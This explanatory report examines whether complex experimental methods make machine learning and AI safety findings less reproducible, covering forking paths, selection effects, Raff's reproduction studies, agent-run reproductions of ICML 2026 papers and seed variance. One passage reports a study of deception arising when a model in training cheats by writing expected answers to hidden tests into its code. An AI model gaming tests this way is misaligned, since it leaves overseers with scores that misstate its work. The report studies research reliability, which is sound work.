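# Methodological complexity and whether AI safety results hold up

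## What holding up means, and three ways complexity can threaten it

AI safety researchers study how to keep AI systems from causing harm, and much of their work is experimental. They change a language model's internal workings and observe how its behaviour changes. They train small detectors to spot when a model is lying, try to remove dangerous knowledge from it, and attack its safeguards to see whether they fail. Every such experiment involves many decisions about models, data, settings and scoring, and the published finding depends on those decisions to varying degrees. Methodological complexity is a loose name for that dependence.

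Findings that rely on more complex methods may fail more often when somebody else tests them. If so, a reader should apply a complexity penalty, which means lowering one's confidence in a result because it depends on many or delicate decisions. Testing this suspicion mostly requires evidence, but part of the case needs only arithmetic. We start with the arithmetic because the word "complexity" covers several different dangers.

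### An invented experiment

Suppose a team wants to make a chatbot less sycophantic, meaning less ready to agree with whatever the user believes. The team writes 100 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair inviting flattery and the other candour. It records the model's activations (the numbers a neural network computes internally while processing an input) at layer 14 for each prompt, then subtracts the average for the flattering prompts from the average for the candid ones to get a direction. The model then answers 200 new questions from users who hold some false belief, while the team adds the direction, multiplied by four, to the activations at layer 14. A second language model, the judge, marks whether each answer agrees with the user's false belief. The chatbot agrees in 80 of the 200 answers without the intervention and in 60 with it. The difference is just statistically significant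 at the usual 5% level, and the team reports that its technique reduces sycophancy.

To get this result, the team had to choose the model, the prompt pairs, the layer, the position in the prompt at which to read the activations, the method of turning them into a direction, and the strength of four. They also had to choose the test questions, the sampling temperature (how random the model's wording is), the seed (the number that fixes the random parts of a run), the judge, the judge's instructions, the measure of success, and a rule for answers too garbled to score. These are thirteen protocol choices, meaning decisions in an experiment that a reasonable researcher could have made differently.

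*Forking paths in financial economics* (2024) gives a formula for the number of distinct paths through an experiment. If the experiment has J steps and step j offers r_j options, there are r_1 × r_2 × … × r_J paths. With only two options at each of the thirteen choices, the sycophancy team could have run 8,192 different experiments. These forking paths are the defensible analyses a researcher could have run, and the reader sees only one of them.

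### Reproduction, replication and robustness

A second team could try to reproduce the result, which means keeping the setup the same, running the original code or writing its own from the paper's description, and seeing whether it gets the same counts of 80 and 60. It could try to replicate the result, which means testing the same claim with something new, such as 200 fresh questions, another chatbot or an independently designed implementation. Or it could test the result's robustness, which means checking whether the conclusion still holds after reasonable changes to the protocol choices, such as using layer 12 instead of 14, a strength of three or a different judge.

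Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by “Reproducible”?*, reviewed 101 papers and found that the word was used for eight separate topics. In their scheme, a new team that writes its own code is doing replication. In this report, a new implementation counts as reproduction if it is meant to match the original numbers under the original setup, because it tests whether the published method produces the published result.

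A result can pass one check and fail another. The sycophancy code might return exactly 80 and 60 while fresh questions show no drop. *What is a claim in ML-oriented research*, a post by the computer scientist Jessica Hullman, treats reproduction as the minimum, since nobody should expect a result on new data if it does not come back on the same data. One commenter on the post, who works between psychology and linguistics, disagreed. They could almost never reproduce published statistics from the authors' own data, and thought this carried no information about whether the underlying claim would replicate. Sloppy record-keeping can make a true finding impossible to reproduce. For someone deciding whether to rely on a safety technique, replication and robustness are the checks that matter.

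### Four things called complexity

An experiment can be complex because it has many steps between the raw materials and the reported figure, or because it involves many protocol choices. Some of those choices may be fragile, meaning that a reasonable alternative would change the conclusion. The paper may or may not disclose the choices made.

These vary separately. A long training pipeline that uses a standard library at its default settings has many steps but leaves researchers few choices to make. A test that asks one model one question has hardly any steps, yet its result may depend entirely on the wording. Disclosure can mislead because it is the part a reader sees. Someone who judges complexity by the length of the appendix will penalize the team that candidly lists all thirteen choices, and not the team that mentions three.

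### Selection

Suppose that the sycophancy direction does nothing whatever. A single comparison, planned in advance, will still cross the 5% threshold one time in twenty. If the team runs m independent comparisons and reports whichever succeeds, the chance of at least one false success is

1 − 0.95^m

which is 14% for three comparisons and 40% for ten. Five yes-or-no choices create 2^5 = 32 pipelines, and for 32 the chance is 81%. The inflation that comes from choosing the protocol after seeing which one works is a selection effect. It does harm even where the effect is real, since the best-looking of 32 estimates will usually be too large.

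The modern form of this worry comes from psychology. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) played one of two songs to 20 undergraduates and asked for their dates of birth. After adjusting for the age of each student's father, they found that those who had heard "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger than those who had heard the control song (p = 0.040). The researchers reached the impossible conclusion that a song had made people younger, using real data and legitimate statistics, by making ordinary choices about data collection and analysis without disclosing them.

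They then measured how much such freedoms raise the false-positive rate, running each scenario on 15,000 simulated samples of pure noise. Letting a researcher choose between two outcome measures or their average raised the rate from 5% to 9.5%. The rate was 7.7% when the researcher could add ten observations per group after a nonsignificant first test, 11.7% when they could choose whether to control for gender, and 12.6% when they could choose whether to drop one of three conditions. With all four freedoms together, it was 60.7%.

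Those figures are lower than the formula would suggest because the analyses are correlated, which matters for any penalty based on counting. Three independent tests would have produced 14.3% false positives, but Simmons and colleagues found 9.5%. Their two outcome measures had a correlation of 0.5, and the third was the average of the two, so a false positive on one tended to appear on the others. Combining all four freedoms in every possible way would make 72 analyses, and 72 independent tests would produce at least one false positive 97.5% of the time. The actual rate was 60.7%, which is what about 18 independent tests would give. In the sycophancy experiment, a pipeline that reads layer 14 and one that reads layer 15 face the same questions and will often get the same answers. Running both therefore adds little to the chance of a false positive, less than changing the questions and the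 judge together would.

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) measured this in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, using 66 image classifiers that researchers had tested on the same benchmark, ImageNet. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. They calculate that about this much similarity lets researchers test about four times as many models on the same images before the scores become unreliable.

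Their paper also distinguishes choices fixed beforehand from choices made along the way. If a team settles on k models before looking at a test set of n examples, the largest error among its k scores grows roughly as √(log k / n). If each new model can depend on earlier scores, a simple strategy can bias the result by as much as √(k/n). For 32 pipelines and 200 questions, ignoring constants, the first formula gives 13 percentage points and the second gives 40. The sycophancy team's whole effect was 10 points. The 40-point figure is a worst case, and Mania and colleagues wrote their paper because popular benchmarks had held up much better under years of heavy reuse than that worst case would imply.

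None of this requires anyone to try 32 pipelines. That was the contribution of Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, who distinguished four ways of arriving at a test:

- running the only test there is;
- choosing one test from many before seeing the data;
- running one test, but a test that would have been different had the data come out differently;
- running many tests and reporting the best.

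Gelman and Loken argue that researchers accused of running many analyses and reporting the best are not cleared by having run only one, if the data determined which one they ran. Suppose the sycophancy team glances at its activations, sees the cleanest separation at layer 14, and runs a single comparison there. If other prompts had put the cleanest separation at layer 20, the team would have run the comparison there instead. The 5% guarantee applies to a procedure across all the data it could have been used on. This procedure tests whichever layer looks best, even if noise made it look that way, so its false-positive rate can exceed 5% even when the team acts in good faith.

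They add that multiplicity is a serious problem when effects and samples are small and measurements are noisy, but much less of one when differences and samples are large. If the direction had cut sycophantic answers from 80 to 5, no plausible amount of searching across layers would explain the drop.

### Narrow working range

Now suppose the direction does work, but only at layers 13 to 15, at strengths between three and five, and with prompts of a certain style. An effect's working range is the set of protocol choices under which it appears. A second team that has to guess the details may choose settings outside that range and find no effect.

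If a replicator falls inside the range on each of k undisclosed choices with probability q, independently, the chance of getting all of them right is q^k. At q = 0.95, three choices leave an 86% chance of success and ten leave 60%, so ten small gaps in a methods section are enough to make four in ten honest replications of a real effect fail. The fragility of each choice can matter more than the number of choices, since three at q = 0.8 bring the chance down to 51%, worse than ten at 0.95. Assuming independence is a simplification, because a strength that suits layer 14 might wreck the model's grammar at layer 20.

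Full disclosure removes this obstacle to replication, because the second team can copy every setting. But the range of settings that work is still narrow, so the technique lacks robustness when someone tries it on a new model, where nothing corresponds exactly to layer 14. Failed replications are also hard to interpret. The original result could have been a fluke, or the replicators could have missed a setting, and the original authors can nearly always suggest one that might explain the failure.

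### Implementation error

The third threat is mistakes, which become more likely with each added step, even if no step involves a choice. If each of s steps has a small, independent chance e of containing an error that alters the result, the chance of at least one such error is 1 − (1 − e)^s. With an illustrative e of 2%, that chance is about 10% for five steps and 45% for thirty.

Hullman describes a case from political science that Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan investigated. Four papers had reported that machine learning predicted the outbreak of civil war better than logistic regression, a much older and simpler statistical method. Kapoor and Narayanan had the code and data for all four papers and reproduced each one's ranking of the models. But all four analyses contained leakage, meaning that information from the test data had got into the training. One team had filled in missing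 values for the training and test sets together, including 95% of those missing from the test set. Others had used variables that were stand-ins for the outcome. After the errors were corrected, machine learning still did better than logistic regression in one of the four papers. Nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers, and rerunning the original code did not reveal them.

Bugs in published results are probably more likely to create an effect than to hide one, because researchers look harder for bugs when a result is disappointing. If a direction fails to reduce sycophancy, the team will look for a bug, but they have less reason to look if it seems to work.

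### The penalty as Bayesian updating

How far should any of this move a reader? Bayes' rule gives the form of the answer. Let the prior be the reader's confidence in the claim before the experiment, the power the chance of a positive result if the claim is true, and the false-positive rate the chance of one if it is false. After a positive result,

confidence = (prior × power) / (prior × power + (1 − prior) × false-positive rate)

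With a prior of 30%, power of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, confidence comes to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.035), or 87%. If the reader suspects that the team had the equivalent of ten independent tries, the false-positive rate is 40% and confidence falls to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.28), or 46%. That is a penalty of 41 points, and every point of it comes from the false-positive rate. (It is slightly too harsh. Ten tries also make it easier to detect a real effect, and with power at 100% the answer would be 52%.)

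| Prior | One planned test (5%) | Three independent tries (14%) | Ten independent tries (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 38% | 18% |
| 30% | 87% | 71% | 46% |
| 50% | 94% | 85% | 67% |

Reading down a column of the table shows how much depends on the prior. This is the main point of Ulrich and Miller (2020), *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability*. In their statistical model, the replication rate depends most on the share of tested ideas that are true, and fields where true effects are rare will replicate badly however well their researchers behave. In the table, ten free tries do about as much damage as dropping from an even prior to a prior of 10%, or somewhat more, so the two views differ largely over how much searching goes on. Ulrich and Miller's argument does leave another possible explanation for the complexity penalty. If researchers build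 elaborate methods mainly for problems where most ideas fail, those methods will have a poor record even if their complexity does no harm.

Statisticians have formal penalties for complexity, but these apply to a method's design choices only when the choices were fitted to the data. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) scores a model as 2k − 2 ln L, where k is the number of free parameters (numbers fitted to the data) and L measures how well the fitted model accounts for those data. Lower scores are better. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) replaces 2k with k ln n for n observations, so with 200 observations the penalty per parameter is 5.3 instead of 2. A useless parameter raises ln L by about half a unit on average because it fits some noise, then loses about half a unit on fresh data, where the noise is different. AIC's penalty cancels the sum of the two. If the sycophancy team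 tried every layer and kept the best, the layer is effectively a free parameter, and the analogy with AIC is sound. If the team fixed layer 14 before the first run because an earlier paper had used it, the layer has absorbed no noise from these data, and AIC would add no penalty. The choice may still be fragile, but that depends on its working range, which neither criterion measures.

### The critique reaches machine learning

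Machine learning researchers mostly search for a score better than the last one, and several of them have concluded that this is much the same habit as psychologists' search for statistical significance. *Ways of knowing in computer science and statistics* (2018) quotes the machine learning researcher Ferenc Huszár, who compared getting a deep learning method to work on a dataset to a statistical test with very little power, since people adjust settings by hand, run several experiments and report the best. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (Gencoglu, van Gils and colleagues, 2019), whose acronym stands for "hypothesizing after the results are known", describes "grad student descent", a pun on the gradient descent algorithm that trains neural networks. Students change a design by trial and error until the score improves, and someone supplies a hypothesis afterwards.

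*The worst of both worlds*, by Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues, gives the fullest comparison of the two fields. It pairs psychology's implicit optimisation for statistical significance with machine learning's implicit optimisation to beat the state of the art, and data transformations that depend on test results with ones that depend on performance comparisons. Machine learning has a further problem with baselines, the existing methods against which a paper compares its own. Researchers have an incentive to tune their own method hard and the baseline lightly, and Hullman and colleagues cite work in which better tuning of the baseline eliminated the reported advantage.

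For experiments on language models themselves there is now a catalogue. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, lists 31 places where a researcher can steer a result, among them:

- switching model versions after seeing first results;
- giving one condition a larger budget of tokens to think with;
- rewording the prompt until the expected behaviour appears;
- changing the rules for parsing answers, or for retrying refusals;
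- testing many metrics and reporting the best;
- leaving pilot studies out of the paper.

Vaccaro explains persuasively why this area is especially exposed. Experiments on people are flexible, but each extra version takes months and costs money. Ordinary benchmarking is cheap, but the test set and metric are fixed. Experiments that put custom prompts to a chatbot, such as the sycophancy study, are flexible and cost pennies to repeat. To demonstrate this, Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of one study on whether an irrelevant number pulls a model's numerical estimates towards it. The results ranged from a reversed effect to one stronger than people usually show. Some of that spread must reflect real differences among the nine models and five questions, so it is as much evidence that results hold only under narrow conditions as that researchers have room to select them. A paper reporting only three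 models whose results fit its claim would mislead in either case.

Being able to rerun a paper's code gives less assurance than one might expect, according to Rohin Shah, who writes the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research. In the comments on issue 56, which covered the paper by Gencoglu and colleagues in 2019, Shah argued that almost all machine learning experiments will replicate in the thin sense that the same code usually gives the same result, even with new seeds. (Teams that start from a paper and whatever materials its authors supply succeed much less often.) He was more worried about forking paths. He also noted that when psychologists rerun a study, some details always change by accident, so a result that comes back has passed a small test of robustness that rerunning identical code on identical data doesn't provide.

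A reader of the newsletter objected that a second, similar experiment is what replication means, and that a result produced by searching through noise would fail it. The objection is correct for pure flukes, provided that the second experiment uses fresh data. But Shah was concerned with results that are real but hold only in a narrow range of settings. A researcher can always build another environment of the kind the algorithm handles well, and the algorithm will do well there too. For the same reason, Shah doubted that preregistration (publicly committing to a hypothesis and method before collecting data) would help machine learning much. Researchers would register experiments very like the ones that had suggested the theory, and would work much more slowly. Shah gave the example of a recent paper he had co-written, for which the team designed four environments where they expected their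 method to succeed and one where they expected it to fail.

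## Attempts to reproduce machine learning and AI safety papers

Between 2012 and 2017, Edward Raff tried to write working versions of the methods in 255 machine learning papers without looking at their authors' code. He succeeded with 162 (63.5%). *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) compares the successes with the failures on 26 features of each paper, several of which capture some form of complexity. The papers date from 1984 to 2017, so they predate modern language models, but the study is still the most direct test of whether complex methods fail to reproduce more often.

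Raff counted a paper as reproduced if his own code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. If a paper claimed that a method ran 700 times faster, a speed-up of 300 times was enough. If it ranked a new algorithm against older ones, 90% of the rankings had to match. As a last resort, he accepted numbers within 10% of the published ones.

| Feature of the paper | Reproduced | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Method needs up to 500 lines of code | 82 of 103 | 80% |
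| 500 to 1,500 lines | 50 of 88 | 57% |
| More than 1,500 lines | 30 of 64 | 47% |
| Hyperparameters given | 138 of 192 | 72% |
| Hyperparameters not given | 21 of 55 | 38% |
| Has an appendix | 60 of 101 | 59% |
| Has no appendix | 102 of 154 | 66% |
| Needs a computing cluster | 0 of 10 | 0% |
| Authors answered questions | 22 of 26 | 85% |
| Authors did not answer | 1 of 24 | 4% |

Reproduction succeeded steadily less often as the algorithm needed more code (p = 2.9 × 10⁻⁵). The odds of success were about 3.9 to 1 for the shortest methods and 0.9 to 1 for the longest, a factor of 4.4. Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that the researcher chooses and the model does not learn. Papers that reported their hyperparameters, or explained how the researchers chose them and from what range, had 4.1 times the odds of success of papers that did neither. On these figures, a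 reader deciding how far to trust a paper would learn about as much from checking whether it reports its hyperparameters as from estimating the length of its code.

Superficial signs of complexity did not predict whether Raff could reproduce a paper. He reproduced 62% of the papers he judged intimidating at first glance and 64% of the rest. The difference in reproduction rate between papers with and without an appendix could also easily be due to chance.

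Papers with more equations per page failed to reproduce more often (p = 0.004). Raff tested whether this was because equations mark harder algorithms or because they make a paper harder to read. He found a significant link between equation density and readability (p = 0.001) but not between equation density and difficulty (p = 0.239), so the result may not be further evidence for a complexity penalty. The most readable papers averaged 2.25 equations per page, and the others averaged between 3.6 and 3.9.

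The p-values warrant some caution, since 26 tests at the 5% level should produce one or two false positives by chance. After a crude correction, multiplying each p-value by 26, those for code length and hyperparameters are still far below 0.05. The p-value for equations rises to about 0.10, so that finding is weak.

Raff's measure of difficulty, the length of the program, may be biased by whether he succeeded. When he never got a method working and its authors had released no code, he estimated from experience how long the program would have been. Months of failed attempts may well make a program seem longer. Readability, the best predictor of whether he reproduced a paper, may be partly circular for a similar reason. Raff scored it by how many times he had to read a paper before he felt he had implemented everything in it. He reproduced all 45 of the papers that took one reading and only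 14 of the 75 that took six or more, but part of that difference may arise because people reread papers they are struggling to reproduce.

### Why the reproductions failed

Raff wrote to the authors about 50 of the papers. He reproduced 23 of these, compared with 139 of the other 205 (68%), so he was presumably writing about the harder cases. The largest difference in the table is between papers whose authors replied and papers whose authors did not. The simplest explanation is that authors supplied details missing from their papers, which would fit with many methods having a narrow working range. Raff points out that a reply may also have motivated him to keep trying. Authors may also be more willing to discuss a method that works.

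He did not record at the time why each attempt failed. Looking back, he blamed ambiguous notation, steps missing from the description, equations whose derivatives he had to work out himself, and small unstated details that turned out to matter a great deal. He rarely suspected that a result was false.

These failures mostly occurred because the methods were poorly described, and they bear on only part of the case for a complexity penalty. Lines of code measure the number of steps in a method, but Raff did not count protocol choices or check which of them were fragile. This kind of test also cannot detect selection effects, since a faithful copy of a pipeline chosen because it scored well by luck will give the same inflated result on the same data.

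Raff states the study's other limits. The table shows only correlations, and he made all 255 attempts himself, choosing papers partly for a software library he was building. He reproduced 27 of 28 deep learning papers and none of the six Bayesian ones, which may reflect his own background as much as the papers themselves.

### Time instead of success

*Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (Raff, 2021) analyzes how long each reproduction took, rather than only whether it succeeded. It uses survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live. One of Raff's reproductions took four and a half years of intermittent work, so a yes-or-no verdict would have recorded it as a failure if he had stopped after four.

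Raff could date 90 of the 162 successes from the public history of his code and his own reading records. They took 219 days on average, with a median of 54. For the 93 failures he assumed 219 days of unsuccessful effort each, and using the median instead made no qualitative difference. He then fitted a Cox model, which has the form

λ(t | x) = λ₀(t) × exp(β · x)

Here λ is the rate at which attempts still unfinished at time t succeed, λ₀ is a baseline rate common to all papers, x is the list of a paper's features, and β gives each feature's weight. A feature with exp(β) = 2 doubles the rate.

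When the model included every feature at once, difficulty was still significant (p = 0.03), but the rate did not fall steadily as methods got longer. The model multiplied the rate by 1.56 for the shortest methods, 0.66 for those of medium length, and 0.98 for the longest. Equations (p = 0.74) and hyperparameters (p = 0.49) were no longer significant. Readability kept its strong effect, which may include some of the effect of disclosure, since readable papers are probably also the ones that state their settings. Raff warns that these p-values are approximate because he had to add a penalty term to get the model to fit.

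A more flexible model, built from decision trees, predicted the order of the reproduction times better. It scored 0.80, compared with 0.73 for the first model and 0.5 for guessing. Difficulty, equations and hyperparameters all mattered again, but some equations now helped, and papers with up to five per page took less time than papers with none. Across all these analyses of one man's records, the advantage of short algorithms is fairly stable. The effect of equations depends on the model, and penalizing papers for looking mathematical would have little support.

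Raff wanted better data, but calculated that 125 people repeating his eight-year effort would need a thousand years between them.

### Coding agents at ICML 2026

Coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs on their own, have made reproducing papers more practical. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, joined the website AlphaXiv in a challenge to reproduce the papers of that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Each entrant had an agent try to reproduce a paper and published a logbook of what it ran and found. An automated judge graded the logbooks, and Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026) lists several thousand dollars' worth of computing credits as prizes.

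Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks in 19 days, covering 2,226 papers and 35,908 claims. The participants fully reproduced 266 papers (12%), verified at least one claim in 51% of the papers, and falsified or contested at least one in 23%. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers.

Failures clustered heavily by paper, with every claim verified in 12% of papers and none in 49%. The logbooks of the two leading entrants covered between five and six claims each. If a typical paper had five claims that succeeded or failed independently, each claim would need a 65% chance of success for 12% of papers to pass on all five. Only about one paper in 200 would then have no verified claim. The clustering is what we would expect if the outcome usually depended on something affecting the whole attempt,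 such as missing code, too little computing power or a careless entrant. Fragile choices in individual experiments would spread the failures more evenly, unless all of a paper's experiments shared the same fragile setup.

SAI, a company co-founded by the University of Chicago computer scientist Chenhao Tan, reviewed all 168 papers that ICML 2026 had picked for talks, the top 0.7% of 23,918 submissions, and used AI agents to rerun their experiments. A Chinese news report, 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), says that SAI completed 105 full reproductions, of which 34 confirmed more than 40% of the paper's claims and 8 confirmed more than 80%. 程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, gives the same 34 and 8, but out of 92 papers with at least five checkable claims. The share above 80% is therefore 8% if the total is 105 and 9% if it is 92.

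Raff counted an attempt as successful if he reproduced at least 75% of a paper's claims, and 63.5% of the papers he tried met that standard. He could spend months on a paper and write to its authors, and most of the papers needed only a desktop computer, so the lower success rates in later attempts don't mean that machine learning has become several times less reproducible.

Neither effort offers much of a breakdown by complexity. Abid's headline figures do not separate simple methods from complicated ones. SAI grouped papers by whether they had at least one, three or five checkable claims, and found that the median share confirmed stayed between 28% and 30%. This is very weak evidence against a complexity penalty, because a paper can make many claims about a simple method. The groups also overlap. If the two news reports describe the same set of papers, 92 of the 105 are in all three groups,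 so the medians could hardly have differed.

### Missing code, small tests and agent error

Only 104 of the 168 papers in SAI's review had public code. SAI's agents often found that this code had missing files, incomplete instructions, or dependencies (other people's software it relies on) that no longer worked. Four papers used AI models that their providers have since withdrawn, so nobody can now reproduce those results exactly.

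An audit of another conference found the same kind of gap. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues sampled 100 experimental papers at random and had an AI agent compare each with its code. They could retrieve code for 87. The agent found the code behind every result it traced for only 8 papers. It reported 609 discrepancies, a median of seven per paper, and most concerned code that was incomplete or didn't do what the paper described. *ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) instead draws on the public complaints that users file when they try to run released code.

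The cost of running experiments at full scale also limits reproduction. SAI estimated that the median cost of fully rerunning a paper in its sample was about $8,900. Seventeen of the 105 papers would cost more than $100,000 each, and the most expensive would cost nearly $2.2 million. When SAI excluded experiments that it never started, stopped early or lacked the hardware for, the median share of claims confirmed rose from 28–30% to 42–50%. These experiments therefore account for roughly a quarter of the shortfall from 100%. In Hugging Face's challenge, entrants who could not afford the full experiment could run a smaller one, label it "toy" and receive half the points.

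Differences in computing needs make the complexity penalty harder to test with data like these. Elaborate methods often need more computing power, and a paper that needs a lot of it can go unconfirmed even if nothing is wrong with it. Raff had access to a cluster but still failed to reproduce any of the ten papers that needed one.

Agent error is harder to measure, but the challenge's public records provide some evidence of it. A forum user replying to ProCreations, the second-place entrant, rebuilt the leaderboard from these records and found 405 claims, from 240 papers, for which one logbook had earned the verdict "verified" and another "falsified". For 142 of ProCreations' 267 falsifications, another entrant had verified a claim with identical wording.

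One of these conflicts concerned a mathematical corollary about a parameter α. ProCreations tested it at α = 2/3, the endpoint of the range the corollary covers, and found that it failed. Another entrant found that it held at four values between 0.1 and 0.5, and attributed a miss at 0.66 to slow convergence. The judge, a single language model, graded each logbook on the evidence it contained and accepted both. The forum user concluded that a verdict applies to the logbook, not the paper, and thought the endpoint test was the better experiment. Reproducers' own choices can also change a result, as the choice of α did here.

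Some falsifications needed no experiment. In *Falsification logbook* (ProCreations), the entrant rejected all six claims of a paper on relational reasoning in language models by doing arithmetic on the paper's own tables. The paper reported a 45% drop on one test where its data implied 35%. That mistake is worth correcting, but the models may still be bad at relational reasoning. Abid acknowledges that other falsifications were wrong.

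Agents seem more dependable when they compare a paper with its code than when they design a test. Eleven machine learning researchers checked 120 of the discrepancies that Iversen and colleagues' system reported, and judged 1.7% of them incorrect. Agents can also do very well at reproduction on a favourable set of papers. *Replicating ML Papers with Agents* describes twelve runs over four papers in which the agent matched all 158 of its targets. But the agent drew up the targets itself from each paper's claims, and repeated runs divided the same paper into different targets.

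Even after these allowances, some of the failures reflect faults in the papers. One paper in SAI's review claimed that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released version had trained 6.31%. Another included a table of scores from a judge model that did not appear in its code. The Hugging Face challenge revealed a flawed theorem about robustness, a loss function (the quantity that training minimises) that differed between the paper and the code, and an evaluation distorted by padding tokens. Several authors confirmed the problems and began correcting them.

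Mistakes like these are the third threat from complexity, the one that grows with the number of steps. 程 also describes a study from late 2025 in which a system based on GPT-5 searched published AI papers for objective errors. It flagged at least one in 99.2% of them. Most of the errors were probably harmless, but 31% of papers from the NeurIPS conference and 24% from the ICLR conference had one that could affect how a reader interprets the results. The average number of errors per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Longer and more complicated papers could explain the rise, but so could authors working in more of a hurry.

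### Safety papers

Zephaniah Roe has complained about well-received AI safety papers that do not hold up, but without naming any, so the complaint can't be checked. Still, a good reception is plausibly a poor guide to whether a paper holds up. Raff found no significant difference in reproduction success between publication venues, and SAI's low scores came from papers that ICML had singled out. *Position* (2025), which calls on machine learning conferences to open a track for refutations and critiques, lists prominent papers that other researchers have publicly contested. One of them, on protecting privacy in training data, won an outstanding paper award at ICML in 2022.

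In the exchange with Roe, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguished between results that are sound but fiddly and results that are misleading. Fiddly results hold only within a narrow range of settings, while misleading ones might come from selection, a bug or a comparison with a badly tuned rival method. Someone who wants to build on a technique has reason to worry about both, but someone who only wants to know whether a phenomenon exists should worry much more about misleading results.

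Reproduction rates are bad at separating fiddly results from misleading ones. Fiddly results tend to fail, particularly when the paper leaves out a setting, while misleading ones can reproduce perfectly. Raff's later paper cites an example from outside safety. Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach tried to reproduce 18 neural recommendation algorithms, which suggest things like films or products, and managed 7 with reasonable effort. A better-tuned older method outperformed 6 of those 7, so the main message of those 6 papers was wrong even though their results reproduced. Some of the 11 algorithms they didn't reproduce may still be good.

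To separate the two, someone has to work on one paper long enough to find out why it failed. Second Look Research, which replicates AI safety papers, published replications in 2026, some of which succeeded. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge's *MLRC 2026* (2026) announces 16 accepted papers, including reproductions and new tests of whether published findings generalise, for an official track at this year's NeurIPS conference. These numbers are far smaller than 2,226, and because replicators choose which papers to test, their results cannot provide a failure rate for the field, though they can show why a particular paper failed.

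Bulk reproduction also suits safety research badly because it can mean testing a different model from the one in the paper. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, the challenge's guide for agents, let them replace a closed model with a similar open one unless the model was itself the research contribution. This is sensible for a paper about a new training algorithm. But safety papers often make claims about how particular models behave, and for those claims the swap turns a reproduction into a replication with a new model. If the effect disappears, the original result may still be correct for the original model.

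Some entries tested even less than that. *The Obfuscation Atlas*, an ICML 2026 paper, used probes, which are small detectors that read a model's activations, to study where deception arises when a model learns to write code by trial and error. The training environment was built so that the model could cheat by writing the expected answers to hidden tests into its program. JIghomena's entry in the *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge* gave five mathematics problems to Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial model, through its public interface, and the model got two right. That interface returns text but not activations, so the experiment could not have tested a probe.

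## How far seeds, settings and analysis choices move a conclusion

To find out how far a conclusion depends on protocol choices, researchers have to vary the choices while keeping the question fixed. Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains programs by rewarding whatever works, have been doing this for almost a decade. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) used an algorithm called TRPO to teach a simulated robot to run. They trained it ten times, changing only the seed, then split the runs into two groups of five and compared the averages. The groups differed at p = 0.0016, although only chance separated them. This was one of 126 ways to split the ten runs, so the experiment shows that averages of five seeds can mislead, but not how often they do.

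Scores also depended on the code and settings. Three published implementations of TRPO scored 1,939, 834 and 205 on the running task with the same network size. Another algorithm, PPO, scored 2,201 with a small network and −1,180 with a larger one.

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, compared sources of random variation in benchmark scores on five tasks, randomizing one source at a time. Drawing a different sample of data moved the scores most. A network's random starting values usually produced less than half as much variance, and randomness in the hyperparameter search produced about as much as the starting values. The total noise was of the same order as the improvement a typical new paper reported over the previous best.

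### Gains on reasoning benchmarks

In early 2025 many teams were publishing ways to make small language models better at mathematics, mostly through reinforcement learning. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) checked how much of this progress was noise. They tested nine open models on AIME'24 (30 problems from an American school competition), AMC'23 (40 problems from another) and MATH500 (500 problems), varying only how they ran the tests.

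| What changed | Largest movement in a model's score |
|---|---|
| Seed | 15 points on AIME'24, 13 on AMC'23 |
| Temperature | 15 points |
| Top-p, which limits the model to its likelier next words | 8 points |
| Computing cluster | 8 points on AIME'24 |
| Evaluation software | 4.5 points on AIME'24 |

One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so a 15-point swing is four or five problems. The paper reports the variation between seeds as a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points, but the larger figures are probably ranges. If a model answers 30 problems independently, the standard deviation of its score cannot exceed √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points, and the highest in the paper's AIME'24 results is 8.9. Seed noise probably also explains some of the other differences in the table. For example, the software comparison averaged only three runs per model, and its other model scored 26.6 with both programs.

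Hochlehnert and colleagues then re-scored published models on fixed hardware and software. They tuned the sampling settings for each model and averaged ten runs on the smaller tests. The models below all descend from R1-Distill-1.5B, which DeepSeek trained to imitate its much larger R1. The figures after ± are standard deviations between runs.

| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
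| R1-Distill-1.5B (starting point) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 | 85.1 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 | 84.1 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 | 84.2 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 | 86.6 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 ± 5.9 | 24.0 ± 4.1 | 86.6 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 87.9 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 |

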